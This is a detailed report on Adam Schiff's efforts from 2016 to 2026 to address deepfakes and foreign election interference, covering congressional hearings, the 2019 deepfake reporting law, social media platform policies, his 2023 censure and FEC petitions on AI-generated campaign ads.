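# Adam Schiff on AI, deepfakes and foreign interference in US elections

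## From Russian hacking in 2016 to the deepfake warnings of 2018 and 2019

Adam Schiff is a Democratic senator from California. Before he entered the Senate in December 2024, he spent almost 24 years in the House of Representatives, where he became nationally known for his work on the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the CIA and the other US spy agencies. He became the committee's senior Democrat in 2015 and chaired it from 2019 to 2023, so he had a leading role in Congress's inquiries into Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. Since 2018 he has also warned about deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not.

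Schiff's early warnings were about foreign interference, meaning covert or deceptive action by a foreign state or its agents to affect another country's election. His bills since 2023 deal mostly with advertisements by American campaigns. Such laws may do nothing to stop foreign spy agencies, even though they can use the same software as campaign consultants.

### Russia's operation in 2016

Russia interfered in the 2016 US election in two main ways. Officers of the GRU, its military intelligence agency, hacked the Democratic National Committee and the email account of John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, and released the stolen material through fake online personas and WikiLeaks. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg, ran social media accounts on which its staff posed as Americans, some as Black Lives Matter activists. US intelligence agencies concluded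 that Moscow wanted to hurt Clinton's chances and weaken public faith in the democratic process, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023).

In his opening statement at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on June 13, 2019, Schiff said his main worry in 2016 had been that Russia would start slipping forged documents in among the real ones (transcript in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, 2019). He said such a forgery would be almost impossible to pick out or rebut, and that even a victim who did expose it would do so too late. The authentic material makes the fake more credible, because a candidate who has had to admit that a thousand leaked emails are real will struggle to convince people that one more is forged.

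Deepfakes extended this fear from documents to video and audio. They also meant that a hacker would not need to steal anything. In one scenario Schiff gave in 2019, a hacker claims to have stolen a recording of a private conversation between two world leaders, when no such conversation took place.

### The letter to Dan Coats and the law that followed

Schiff first raised deepfakes with the intelligence agencies on September 13, 2018, in a letter to Dan Coats, President Trump's director of national intelligence. Two members from Florida signed with him, the Democrat Stephanie Murphy and the Republican Carlos Curbelo. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers ask intelligence community for 'deepfakes' assessment* (2018) quotes the three as "deeply concerned" that malicious foreign actors would soon use the technology. They also feared that deepfakes could "undermine public trust in recorded images and videos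 as objective depictions of reality". This loss of trust is a separate harm from voters believing a false recording, and it can happen even if no foreign state ever releases a successful fake.

In the letter, the members asked for a report, with an unclassified version for the public. According to FedScoop's *Congress wants the Intelligence Community to weigh in on how to counter 'deepfakes'*, the report was to cover how foreign actors could use deepfakes, any confirmed or suspected cases, the countermeasures the government had or could develop, and the responsibilities of the intelligence agencies. The members also wanted to know what Congress could do. They gave Coats until December 14, five weeks after that year's midterm elections. An aide to Schiff told CyberScoop that the request "wasn't pegged to the election", because a substantial review would take time.

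In January 2019 Coats and other intelligence chiefs told Congress that they expected hostile foreign actors to try to use deepfakes to sow discord, according to The Hill's *House Intel to take first major deep dive into threat of deepfakes*. Their forecast was much like Schiff's own, but it fell well short of the review he had requested. Democrats had just won control of the House, however, and Schiff, now chairman, could try to make the review a legal requirement.

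Schiff sponsored the bill that authorizes the intelligence agencies' activities, according to LegiScan's *Damon Paul Nelson and Matthew Young Pollard Intelligence Authorization Act* (2019). He put into it a $5 million prize competition for deepfake detection technology, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why You Should Pay Close Attention to the Intelligence Authorization Bill*. On July 16, 2019, the House added an amendment requiring an unclassified report on foreign deepfakes, and it passed the bill the next day by 397 votes to 31. Both provisions then went into the annual defense act, which Trump signed on December 20. WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019), a law firm's summary, calls the result the first federal law on deepfakes.

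Much of the reporting duty resembles the 2018 letter. The U.S. Code section *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* gave the director 180 days, until mid-June 2020, to report to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The report had to assess what China and Russia in particular could do, how foreign governments were using or might use deepfakes and machine-written text, what technology could counter them, and which offices should take the lead.

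The statute also gives the director a second duty, which does not appear in the reported contents of the letter. The director must notify the committees each time a foreign entity has tried, is trying or will try to aim such material at US elections or domestic politics. This applies only if the intelligence is credible and the director can attribute the campaign to a foreign government, a body affiliated with one, or a foreign individual. A deepfake that looks Russian but that nobody can trace therefore triggers no notice, and Schiff expected untraceable deepfakes to be common.

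The law also gave the public less than the letter had sought. It made the report unclassified, with room for a classified annex, but only required the director to send it to the committees. Rob Miller's *Deepfakes*, a Freedom of Information Act request, asked the director's office for a copy and any later updates or notifications. A response was due on January 9, 2023, but the public log lists the request only as awaiting a response. In December 2022, Congress repealed the requirement to send yearly updates but kept the requirement to give notice of attacks on elections.

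### The hearing of June 2019

Schiff had publicly described the threat at the June hearing, six months before the law took effect. He opened with demonstrations. In one clip, a journalist used a clone of his own voice to deceive his mother. Another showed the "puppet master" method, in which one person's head movements control another person's image. A third put Senator Elizabeth Warren's face on the body of the comedian Kate McKinnon. Schiff then showed four portraits, all fake, and asked which were real.

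Schiff then described three scenarios for "2020 and beyond." A state-backed group could make a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. A hacker could offer "stolen" audio of two world leaders. A troll farm, an organization that pays people to post under false identities, could use text-generating software to write false news faster than journalists can check it. Late in the hearing he added a fourth scenario. The Russians had imitated Black Lives Matter in 2016 to divide Americans by race, and he said they might next circulate fake videos of police violence against people of color. He had presented the earlier scenarios as possibilities, but he was much more confident about this one, saying it was "hard to imagine that not happening" when the tools were so cheap and the makers could so easily deny involvement. The damage would not depend on an election, and no correction could undo what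 had already happened in the street.

Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, accepted the danger but said people have always manipulated media. He called AI "an accelerant" to that problem, because computing power was getting cheaper and editing software was getting easier to use. Since researchers published their methods openly, Clark thought the government could measure the rate of improvement and forecast from it, and that it should have started years before. David Doermann said a high school student with a good gaming computer could download free software and train a deepfake model overnight.

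Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, had started the media forensics program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He could say with high confidence whether a particular video was fake, and with the right hardware the analysis would take 15 or 20 minutes. "The problem is doing it at scale", he told Terri Sewell, an Alabama Democrat. The existing tools each caught the output of particular programs, and nobody had combined them into a general system that could screen uploads before they spread. Even simple compression could destroy the traces that analysts look for.

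He also expected the existing detection tools to become less effective. Makers of deepfakes had so far concentrated on deceiving viewers and had not tried to hide the technical evidence. FedScoop's article on the Coats letter described one detection method from that period, which looked for faces that blinked oddly or never blinked, because forgers trained their software on still photographs. Such a flaw helps detection only until forgers learn of it and correct it. Doermann added that some of the same mechanisms that create a fake can also hide the evidence of forgery. He called the contest a race that "may never be won".

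Schiff asked Doermann whether AI could already produce a video that would fool even him without computer analysis. Doermann said yes, for a video in isolation. Schiff then asked whether the best available verdict might someday be a 75 percent likelihood of forgery. Doermann thought so, and compared it to a trial in which each side brings its own expert. Schiff worried that an innocent politician might have no alibi. A candidate can sometimes prove that she was elsewhere at the time a video supposedly shows her, but a forged phone call about a bribe could be set at any hour. Of all the scenarios, this one depends most on technical detection, and Doermann's testimony gave little reason to think detection would be reliable enough.

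Schiff had less evidence for his claim about lasting impressions. He argued that once people have seen a fake, "the damage is largely done", because they never wholly lose the bad impression, even after they learn the truth. He attributed this to psychologists without naming a study. When he asked the witnesses about it, his example was a slowed-down video of Speaker Nancy Pelosi that had spread on Facebook weeks earlier. The video was a cheapfake, meaning that it was misleadingly altered with ordinary editing rather than AI. Clark replied that corrections reach fewer people than the original, and he assumed that only a tiny minority of viewers would learn of the doctoring. Danielle Citron, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, said that people tend to hold on to a falsehood that fits what they already think. Both answers are plausible, but they concern people who never hear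 the correction or who reject it, so they don't establish Schiff's claim that viewers who accept the correction still think worse of the victim.

Citron and her fellow law professor Bobby Chesney had coined another phrase that Schiff used in his opening statement, the "liar's dividend", meaning the advantage liars gain when real evidence can pass for fake. A politician recorded committing a crime can call the recording a deepfake, and the excuse works better the more the public has heard about deepfakes. Citron saw an early case in Trump's denials about the *Access Hollywood* tape, a real recording from 2005 in which he boasted of groping women. Schiff added that the White House had already taught people to call reliable reporting "fake". Chris Stewart of Utah, a Republican member, made the same point with the example of someone who is taped in a real bribe and then denies that the tape is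 real.

The idea is awkward for anyone who gives warnings, since a hearing on deepfakes helps make the excuse believable. Schiff saw the difficulty and asked how teachers could prepare students without teaching them to distrust everything. Citron answered that teachers would have to cover both deepfakes and how people use their existence to escape responsibility. Earlier in the hearing she had told Sewell that the public needed to be "skeptical without being nihilistic". She did not say how a viewer should tell a false video from a false denial in a particular case, and given Doermann's testimony, there may often be no way to.

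### Foreign states, domestic actors and the Biden question

Clint Watts, a former FBI agent who studied influence operations at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia, gave the most detailed testimony on who would use deepfakes. He expected Russia to pursue the technology and thought China might overtake Russia because it had strong AI research and huge stores of data, some of it stolen from the United States. He expected both countries and other authoritarian states to use deepfakes to discredit critics and stir up conflict inside democracies. This part of his testimony matched Schiff's account.

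Watts then said that the greatest threat might come from inside the country and from the private sector. He named oligarchs, corporations, political action groups, public relations firms and well-funded activists as likely customers. His first recommendation to Congress was a law to stop American officials and agencies from making and distributing false content. He also expected foreign operators to look for material that Americans had made, amplify whatever suited them and feed it back. If he is right, a deepfake made by Americans can become part of a foreign operation, which makes domestic and foreign threats hard to separate. In his opening, Schiff had spoken of malign actors "foreign or domestic", but nearly all his examples were foreign.

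Denny Heck, a Democrat from Washington state, asked Citron who should label a synthetic video. She suggested the creator, on the model of campaign finance law, which requires a political ad to say who is behind it. When Heck asked how such a rule could reach a creator abroad, Citron said "We don't", meaning that US law would have no jurisdiction. She suggested that online platforms could label the fakes instead, if anyone found a way to detect them. Heck was reminded of the warning at the gate of Dante's hell to abandon all hope.

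If the law cannot reach a deepfake's maker, deterrence is the remaining option, and Schiff asked Watts about it. He asked what a proportionate response would be if the Russians released a deepfake of Joe Biden, then a candidate for the Democratic nomination, to damage his campaign. Schiff ruled out answering with a deepfake of Vladimir Putin and asked whether Watts preferred a cyber operation or sanctions.

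Watts said the government, the parties and the candidate should first refute false stories with facts, and do so immediately, because a rumor becomes more plausible each time somebody repeats it. He recalled false stories in 2016 of unrest around Incirlik, an air base in Turkey, and said the government should have been able to turn on the cameras there and show that nothing was happening. His second recommendation was offensive cyber operations, and he praised what the National Security Agency had done in 2018. His third was tougher sanctions on troll farms and the front companies that hide them. He later proposed sanctioning individual hackers and propagandists as well, to discourage talented people from taking such jobs. He thought the problem had spread because the United States had not responded.

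Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, saw a flaw in the first step, since someone who can forge a video can also forge the feed from the air base. Watts agreed that the government would need a way to verify the date, time and place of its own footage, and said that the technology was "not quite there yet". Later steps such as sanctions and cyber operations require identifying the culprit, and Schiff had told the same hearing that it would be a constant challenge to tell a hostile intelligence service from a single troll. Watts thought that only the US government had the tools for attribution, but complained that it sometimes took years to confirm what outside researchers had already found. Because an election campaign lasts months, a penalty delayed that long may discourage the next operation but will come too late to help the candidate in the video.

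### The Republican response and the censure of 2023

The committee's senior Republican, Devin Nunes of California, agreed with Schiff about deepfakes but also criticized him. Nunes said he shared the chairman's concern and wanted to add "fake news, fake dossiers, and everything else that we have in politics". He then said the problem was real and joked about the doctored pictures of Schiff that anyone could find online.

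The dossier was a set of unverified reports on Trump and Russia that Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, had compiled with Democratic funding. Schiff had repeated allegations from it at a hearing in March 2017. Less than three months before the deepfakes hearing, every Republican on the committee had signed a letter calling on him to resign as chairman. Nunes's gibe thus seriously accused Schiff of having practiced the political deception he was warning about. Other Republicans treated the technology as a shared problem. John Ratcliffe of Texas told The Hill that deepfakes made misinformation more sophisticated than ever, and Brad Wenstrup of Ohio wanted the committee to consider prison sentences.

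The accusation came to a vote in 2023, after Republicans had regained the House. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed censuring Schiff, which would formally rebuke him but leave him in office. Her first resolution failed on June 14. It cited his claims of collusion and his promotion of the dossier, and proposed a $16 million fine, half the cost of Special Counsel Robert Mueller's Russia investigation, according to Axios' *GOP effort to censure Adam Schiff defeated in House vote* (2023). More than 20 Republicans helped block it. Mary Clare Jalonick of the Associated Press reported that several of them objected to the fine and changed their votes once Luna removed it.

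The House adopted the new version on June 21 by 213 votes to 209, with six members voting present, according to the House Democratic Cloakroom's *Wednesday, June 21, 2023 Daily Floor Review* (2023). No Democrat voted for it. The adopted text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 521* (2023), censures Schiff "for misleading the American public" and for conduct unbecoming a member, and it sends the matter to the Ethics Committee. Its central charge is that he abused a position of trust by claiming to have evidence of collusion that never existed. Tom McClintock, a California Republican who had opposed the first version, made that charge most carefully in the floor debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Raising a Question of the Privileges of the House* (2023). He objected that Schiff, as chairman, had implied access to classified information that did not exist. Neither other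 members nor the public could check such a claim.

Schiff told the Republicans, "You honor me with your enmity", and said he would wear the vote as "a badge of honor". He pointed out that a Republican chairman had first led the committee's Russia investigation. To defend his claim of collusion, he relied mainly on one episode, in which Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, gave internal polling data to a man Schiff described as a Russian intelligence operative, while Russian intelligence was helping the campaign. Schiff said the "proper name" for that was collusion. He also attacked the $16 million fine, which was no longer in the resolution.

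The dispute was partly over the meaning of "collusion". Mueller's investigation did not establish that the Trump campaign had conspired or coordinated with the Russian government, and Republicans took this as proof that Schiff had lied. Schiff used the word more loosely, for contacts that might not be criminal, and the polling data is real evidence of those. That defense does not fully answer McClintock's complaint, which was about what Schiff had led people to think he had seen. Dan Goldman, a New York Democrat, tried to answer it on Schiff's behalf by saying that the polling data had once been classified.

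The resolution did not dispute that Russia had interfered in 2016. Jamie Raskin, who led the Democratic side of the debate, quoted Mueller's finding that it had done so "in sweeping and systematic fashion". But at least one supporter of the censure, Bob Good of Virginia, did not separate interference from collusion, and accused Schiff of inventing "tales of foreign interference and Russia collusion".

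## What Schiff asked of social media companies, and their answers

The slowed-down video of Speaker Nancy Pelosi, which made her seem to slur her words, spread across social media in May 2019. Schiff said the next month that it had drawn millions of views on Facebook within 48 hours. Although it was a cheapfake rather than a deepfake, it came up repeatedly at his deepfakes hearing, partly because the big platforms had handled it differently. Google's YouTube removed it under a policy against deceptive practices. Facebook left it up, but labeled it and showed it to fewer people after outside fact-checkers rated it false. Kern's *Facebook, Google, Twitter Detail How to Address Deepfake Videos* reports that Twitter left it up on the ground that it broke no rule.

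### Section 230 and Citron's proposal

The companies ran almost no legal risk whatever they chose, because Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. At the June 2019 hearing, Schiff asked Danielle Citron how far this immunity went and whether it was "time to do away with that immunity" so that platforms would owe a standard of care. People could then sue a platform that failed to take reasonable precautions. Schiff thought it impractical to pursue the makers of deepfakes, but American courts could at least reach the platforms.

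Citron said courts had read the law so broadly that a site could do no moderation, or even encourage abuse, and stay immune as long as its users supplied the material, although Congress had offered immunity so that sites would feel free to filter offensive posts. She and Benjamin Wittes had drafted an amendment that would limit the protection to a service "that engages in reasonable content moderation practices". A court would judge a platform's moderation as a whole rather than its decision on a single post. A platform that passed would keep its immunity, and only the maker of the deepfake would be liable.

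Citron's amendment was much milder than what Schiff had asked about, and it might not have changed what happened to the Pelosi video. She thought Facebook should have taken the video down, and she advised platforms to remove such manipulations by default once they discovered them. But under her amendment Facebook could have left the video up and kept its immunity, since she told Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that reasonable practices "may be the content moderation practices they use right now". Losing immunity would also only have allowed a lawsuit. Pelosi would still have needed a legal claim, and a public official who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew the material was false or was reckless about whether it was.

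Devin Nunes objected that everything depended on "who is building the filter". He did not oppose removing the Pelosi video, but he said that companies mostly banned conservatives and left up videos attacking Republicans. Citron replied that nobody could filter deepfakes in advance. Her rule would apply after users had reported a video or it had started to spread, and ideology should play no part. When Nunes said the rule would then depend on the definition of "reasonable", she pointed out that all of negligence law depends on that word. Her answer addressed whether courts could apply the standard, but not Nunes's suspicion of the company staff who would apply it first. Those staff would decide which videos look doubtful, and a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to delete them.

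Jim Himes was more alarmed than Nunes, calling Citron's view that the video should have come down one of the scarier things he had heard that morning. He said there had to be a difference between the Russians posting such a video and *Mad* magazine doing it as satire, and he worried about the long tradition of mocking politicians, "who richly deserve being satirized". His time ran out before she could answer, but her replies to other members partly addressed his concern. She exempted satire and parody, and she defended Facebook's decision to leave up a deepfake of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which two British artists had made to test the company. She also accepted that the First Amendment protects many falsehoods, though not those that cause a recognized legal harm such as defamation. The exemption for satire is hard to apply because anyone can repost a joke without its context.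 Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, noted that some readers already take articles in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, for real news.

Clint Watts also used *The Onion* as his example. It had once run doctored pictures of Joe Biden working on his car in the White House driveway, and Watts did not want private companies policing every altered image. He preferred labels, with staff giving priority to posts that were spreading unusually fast, might lead to violence, or were about officials or public institutions. He thought someone should look at a video if it went from 4,000 shares in ten minutes to 16,000 in fifteen. He would also have taken some posts down while staff checked them, which made his position closer to Citron's than it sounded. Citron thought labels were often the best answer, but not for defamatory fakes that people would believe despite a label.

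Schiff did not say at the hearing whether he supported Citron's amendment. In his opening statement, he had asked the companies to voluntarily adopt policies "now", before the 2020 election. He followed up on that request by letter.

### The letters of July 2019

Schiff feared that 2016 "may have just been the prologue", and on July 15 he wrote to the chief executives of Facebook, Google and Twitter. He asked about their formal policies on deepfakes, their research on detecting them and how they had handled the Pelosi video, according to VOA's *House Intelligence Chief Presses Social Media Companies on Deepfake Policies*.

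All three replied on July 31, and none announced a new rule. Facebook wrote that it had consulted more than 50 experts and was considering a policy on deepfakes. Google said it might update its guidelines if it found gaps in them. Twitter promised to remove deepfakes that broke its existing rules on election integrity, but said that any new measure would have to protect "parody, satire and political commentary". Himes had raised much the same concern.

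In its reply, Twitter also said it had found two edited videos of Pelosi on its site, according to The Hill's *Social media companies consider deepfake policy changes after Pelosi video*. The one that appeared to be the slowed-down clip had 797 views. The other, a string of clips that made her seem to stumble over her words, had about 6.37 million because President Trump had posted it. A search for hidden foreign operators would not have caught that video, since the president shared it openly from his own account.

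Schiff concluded that the companies had "begun thinking seriously" about deepfakes but were "far from ready" to keep malicious actors, "whether foreign or domestic", from using their platforms as weapons. His assessment was fair, judging by the letters. Pressure on the companies was bipartisan at this point. In October, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, urged 11 social media companies to develop common standards for synthetic content, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rubio Express Concern over Growing Threat Posed by Deepfakes* (2019).

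### The rules of early 2020

Facebook announced its policy in the first week of January 2020. It would remove videos that were made or altered with AI and would mislead an average person into thinking the subject had said words they did not say. The policy exempted parody, satire, and edits that only cut words or changed their order.

Because the rule covered only AI-manipulated videos, it left out the Pelosi video. Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice president in charge of content policy, confirmed this at a House hearing that week, according to Axios' *Democrats unimpressed with Facebook's new deepfake policy* (2020). Jan Schakowsky, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the hearing, called the policy "wholly inadequate" and asked why fake audio should count when fake images did not. Her question applied to one of Schiff's own scenarios, a deepfake of a candidate silently pocketing a bribe, which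 seems to have fallen outside the ban because it contains no fake speech. Facebook relied on fact-checkers for videos outside the ban. If they rated a video false, the company would reduce its distribution, cover it with a warning and refuse to run it as an ad, according to *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (Bickert, 2020).

Schiff was kinder about Facebook's ban on deepfakes than most Democrats. Biometric Update's *House Intelligence Committee chairman praised Facebook policy on deepfakes* quotes him calling it "a sensible and responsible step" that he hoped YouTube and Twitter would follow. But he noted that it left out cheapfakes, and he doubted whether Facebook could detect deepfakes fast enough to stop them from going viral. Pelosi's deputy chief of staff, Drew Hammill, thought the focus on video-editing technology distracted from Facebook's "refusal to stop the spread of disinformation".

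The other two companies wrote rules that applied whether or not AI was used. On February 3 YouTube restated its ban on videos "technically manipulated or doctored" to mislead users, if they posed "a serious risk of egregious harm", as Tubefilter (2020) reported. The ban did not cover clips taken out of context. Under a policy that took effect on March 5, Twitter would label some doctored videos and photos and probably remove those that might threaten public safety or cause serious harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020).

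In February 2020, before Twitter's labels were ready, Trump shared a video that mixed his State of the Union address with footage of Pelosi tearing up her copy. Her office wanted it removed. Fortune (2020) reported that a Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, asked whether Pelosi's aide Hammill was suggesting that "the President didn't make those remarks and the Speaker didn't rip the speech". Both things had happened, but not in the way the editing implied. Facebook and Twitter left the video up. A rule about synthetic media can't easily cover a video made of real footage, and a broader rule against misleading editing would apply to a good share of ordinary political advertising.

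### Why Schiff relied on the companies

On June 18, 2020, Schiff held a hearing by video link with officials from Facebook, Twitter and Google. Nunes and the other Republicans on the committee boycotted it. In his opening statement, printed in the House Intelligence Committee's *Emerging Trends in Online Foreign Influence Operations* (2020), Schiff gave two reasons why the companies were the most likely to warn of foreign interference. They had technical evidence from their own systems that nobody else could see. He also lacked "complete confidence" that the White House would let the intelligence agencies inform Congress fully and promptly, especially if the interference seemed to help Trump. In effect, he was saying he could not count on the warnings required by the December 2019 law.

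Schiff depended on the goodwill of companies he was also criticizing. Trump had been attacking Twitter, which had added fact-checking labels to his tweets about absentee voting, and Schiff told Axios (2020) he feared the attacks would make it harder to get information from the companies. At the hearing, he praised Twitter for those labels and for its public archive of the influence operations it had removed. He said Google had a reputation as the least transparent of the large firms and asked whether it was simply "keeping its head down". Richard Salgado of Google called that a misperception and pointed to a new quarterly bulletin, but did not commit Google to an archive like Twitter's. Eleven days later, Schiff accused Google and YouTube of deliberately withholding information about misinformation to avoid scrutiny, according to *Adam Schiff accuses social media companies of misinformation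 negligence* (Sanz, 2020).

Schiff's main complaint about the new rules was that they worked too late. He called a policy that identifies misinformation only after millions have seen it "only a partial response at best". He admitted that moderating so much material was daunting. He also suspected that the platforms, which earn money by keeping people engaged, were favoring extreme content. Himes pressed Facebook's head of security policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, on that point. Gleicher said that users did not want divisive content in the long run, but Himes did not believe it and replied that "clickbait is a thing because people like clickbait".

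Schiff's standard would have required platforms to recognize a fake within minutes or hours. Facebook had taken more than a day to label the Pelosi video, and the experts at the 2019 hearing had said that no tool could screen every upload. The companies had a stronger record against fake accounts. Gleicher testified that Facebook had disabled about 1.7 billion of them between January and March 2020, and had found over 99 percent before anyone reported them. It had also taken down 18 coordinated networks that year. A company can act on this kind of deceptive behavior without deciding whether a post is true, so satire is rarely a problem. The method suits foreign interference, because a foreign agent who poses as an American has to hide his identity. It doesn't help when an American politician posts a misleading video under his own name, and Schiff said that "Presidents" as well as foreign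 actors were testing the limits of manipulated media.

### The 2024 letter and the charge of censorship

Schiff wrote to the platforms again at the end of September 2024, about five weeks before the presidential election and while he was running for the Senate. Seven other House Democrats signed the letter. Fox News lists the recipients as the heads of Meta (Facebook's parent company), Instagram, X (formerly Twitter), TikTok, Google, YouTube, Snap and Microsoft. The members complained that Meta, Snap and the chat service Discord had dramatically cut their elections teams after 2022, and that X, Meta and TikTok had not become more open with outside groups that monitor election information. They asked whether the companies would share enforcement data and how the companies treated false claims by politicians. None of the passages quoted in the press mentions AI. The letter covered misinformation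 and possible incitement to violence, a much broader subject than the forgeries Schiff had written about in 2019.

National Review's *Adam Schiff Urges Social Media Platforms to Hammer Out 'Misinformation'* placed the letter in a longer history of official pressure on platforms to restrict speech. Its main example was Twitter and Facebook's October 2020 decision to limit a *New York Post* story about the contents of a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Zuckerberg later apologized for Facebook's part in this and acknowledged that White House pressure had influenced its moderation of posts about COVID-19. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs challenging such pressure lacked standing, so it did not settle how far officials may go in pressing platforms.

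The letter had little power to censor. Its signers were in the House minority and could not compel an answer, and they mostly asked for information. But they also urged the companies to act against political misinformation year-round, and people who think officials should stay out of such decisions have grounds to object. Schiff's earlier pressure on the companies is easier to criticize as censorship, because in 2019 he chaired a committee with subpoena power and wrote to them a month after publicly asking whether they should lose their immunity.

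The laptop story also shows a drawback of acting as quickly as Schiff wanted. A platform that acts before a story goes viral will often have to do so before anyone has established whether it is true. Fox News and National Review reported no reply from any of the companies.

### The rules in 2026

Meta's rules on AI are now clearest for paid political advertising. Since early 2024, advertisers have had to disclose certain uses of AI in political ads, under a policy Meta announced in November 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that minor changes such as resizing or sharpening an image were exempt, and that Google had announced a similar requirement two months before Meta. The requirement still applied in 2026, and in June Meta (2026) began adding information to ads it detects were made with other companies' AI tools. *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the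 company also planned to limit campaign ads in the last week before the November midterms.

For ordinary posts, Meta has dropped part of the system it used on the Pelosi video. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking program in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write corrections. Nineteen House Democrats, including Pelosi, complained about the change to Zuckerberg on August 17, 2026, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026). They wrote that fact-checkers' ratings used to reduce a post's reach, while a note does not. If they are right, Facebook would now do less to limit the spread of an American cheapfake like the Pelosi video than it did in 2019.

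The members asked what rules Meta applied to deepfakes of candidates that users post without paying, and how long it took to remove them. One of their examples was "Emily Hart", a conservative influencer whom a 22-year-old medical student in India had invented with AI tools. She drew millions of views before Instagram removed the account for fraud. No state was involved, so this was not foreign interference, but a foreign agency could use the same method without buying an ad. Meta did not respond to KQED's request for comment on the letter.

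Most of the industry's other promises are voluntary. In February 2024 a group of technology companies signed an accord to detect and counter deceptive AI content in that year's elections. A year later the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, found the companies' policies vague, uneven and hard to evaluate, according to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*. In March 2026 Senator Warner asked social networks and software makers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Adobe and the voice-cloning firm ElevenLabs, for visible watermarks, screening of uploads and faster help for people whom deepfakes impersonate. Schiff's 2019 letters went only to companies that distribute deepfakes.

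## Schiff's attempts to regulate AI-made campaign ads, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Schiff turned to campaign finance law, which governs the people who make and pay for political ads rather than the platforms that carry them. By then, ordinary campaign staff could make deepfakes with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, thought an existing ban on impersonating other candidates could cover deepfakes. Schiff urged the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the six-member body that enforces campaign finance law, to apply the ban to them.

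### A law against impersonation

52 U.S.C. §30124, *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021), bans some false claims to speak or act for a candidate or party. Subsection (a) applies only to candidates for federal office and their employees and agents. They may not pretend to speak or act for another candidate or party "on a matter which is damaging" to that candidate or party. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), "damaging" means that the message is intended to suppress votes for whoever is being impersonated. Subsection (b) applies to everyone but bans only soliciting contributions by pretending to act for a candidate or party.

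The FEC's past cases show how narrow the offense is. In 2000, the campaign of Matta Tuchman, a Republican House candidate in California, sent a letter attacking her Democratic opponent under the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats. Only very small print on the back flap of the envelope revealed the true sender, and the FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. In a later case about a website attacking a candidate named Aanestad, the FEC found no such violation because nothing on the site suggested that Aanestad had made it. Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, cited both cases in his *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*.

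A deepfake attack ad seems more like the website than the letter. A campaign that puts its own name on a fake video of its opponent is lying about what the opponent said, but not about who made the ad. Public Citizen needed the FEC to accept something like the argument that anyone who fabricates a candidate's words is "speaking for" that candidate.

### The petition and Schiff's letters

Public Citizen filed its first petition with the Federal Election Commission on May 16, 2023. On June 22 the commissioners split 3-3 on whether to ask for public comment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2023). Some of them doubted that the law gave the agency any authority over AI ads.

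On July 13, Schiff and 49 colleagues objected in a letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2023). They wrote that the FEC had enforced §30124 before, so seeking comment was well within its authority, and they asked for a detailed justification if it refused again. Public Citizen filed a second petition the same day, asking for a rule that would apply the ban when candidates or their agents misrepresented opponents through deliberately false AI content, unless the ad clearly disclosed that the content was AI-made and did not show real events.

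The commissioners voted unanimously on August 10 to seek comment. Schiff posted that he was glad "the Commission has heard our call", The Hill reported. The letter may have helped, but the commissioners were also considering a revised petition, and some still had doubts about their authority.

On October 3 Schiff wrote again, with 51 colleagues. No Republican signed either letter. Schiff, Luján and colleagues (2023) asked the FEC to state that §30124 applies to deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads, and to require disclaimers in all campaign ads with content made by generative AI. The request for disclaimers was much broader, since it would cover a harmless AI-made background as well as a deepfake, and §30124 does not provide for disclaimers.

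Their legal argument for the first request was weak. They wrote that deceptive AI ads "directly" violate the law because the candidate would be "fraudulently misrepresenting" themselves to voters. But the statute forbids candidates from misrepresenting themselves as acting for somebody else, and they did not explain how an ad that a campaign openly signs would do that.

### Why the FEC declined

The FEC received more than 2,000 comments and voted on the petition on September 19, 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election. The commissioners voted 3 to 1 against starting a rulemaking, with two abstentions, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, a summary by AAPC, the trade association for political consultants. They then voted 5 to 1 to approve a formal notice closing the petition and an interpretive rule, which is guidance that creates no new prohibition.

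In the notice, the Federal Election Commission said the statute was "technology neutral" and already covered impersonation by any means, including AI, so the commissioners would apply it case by case. The interpretive rule lists AI-assisted media, forged signatures and altered documents as ways to commit the offense. Under the rule, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the legal question is whether someone fraudulently claims to act for another candidate or party. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) pointed out that this leaves open whether a deepfake of a candidate's words or actions counts.

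Cooksey wrote in his statement that ads which distort or even fabricate an opponent's words are generally lawful under §30124 if they properly identify their source. He considered a deepfake of an opponent closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts. Several bills in Congress would give the FEC power over deceptive AI ads, and he took this as further evidence that it did not yet have that power. A rule under subsection (a) would also not have covered ads by outside groups, as Public Citizen itself had acknowledged.

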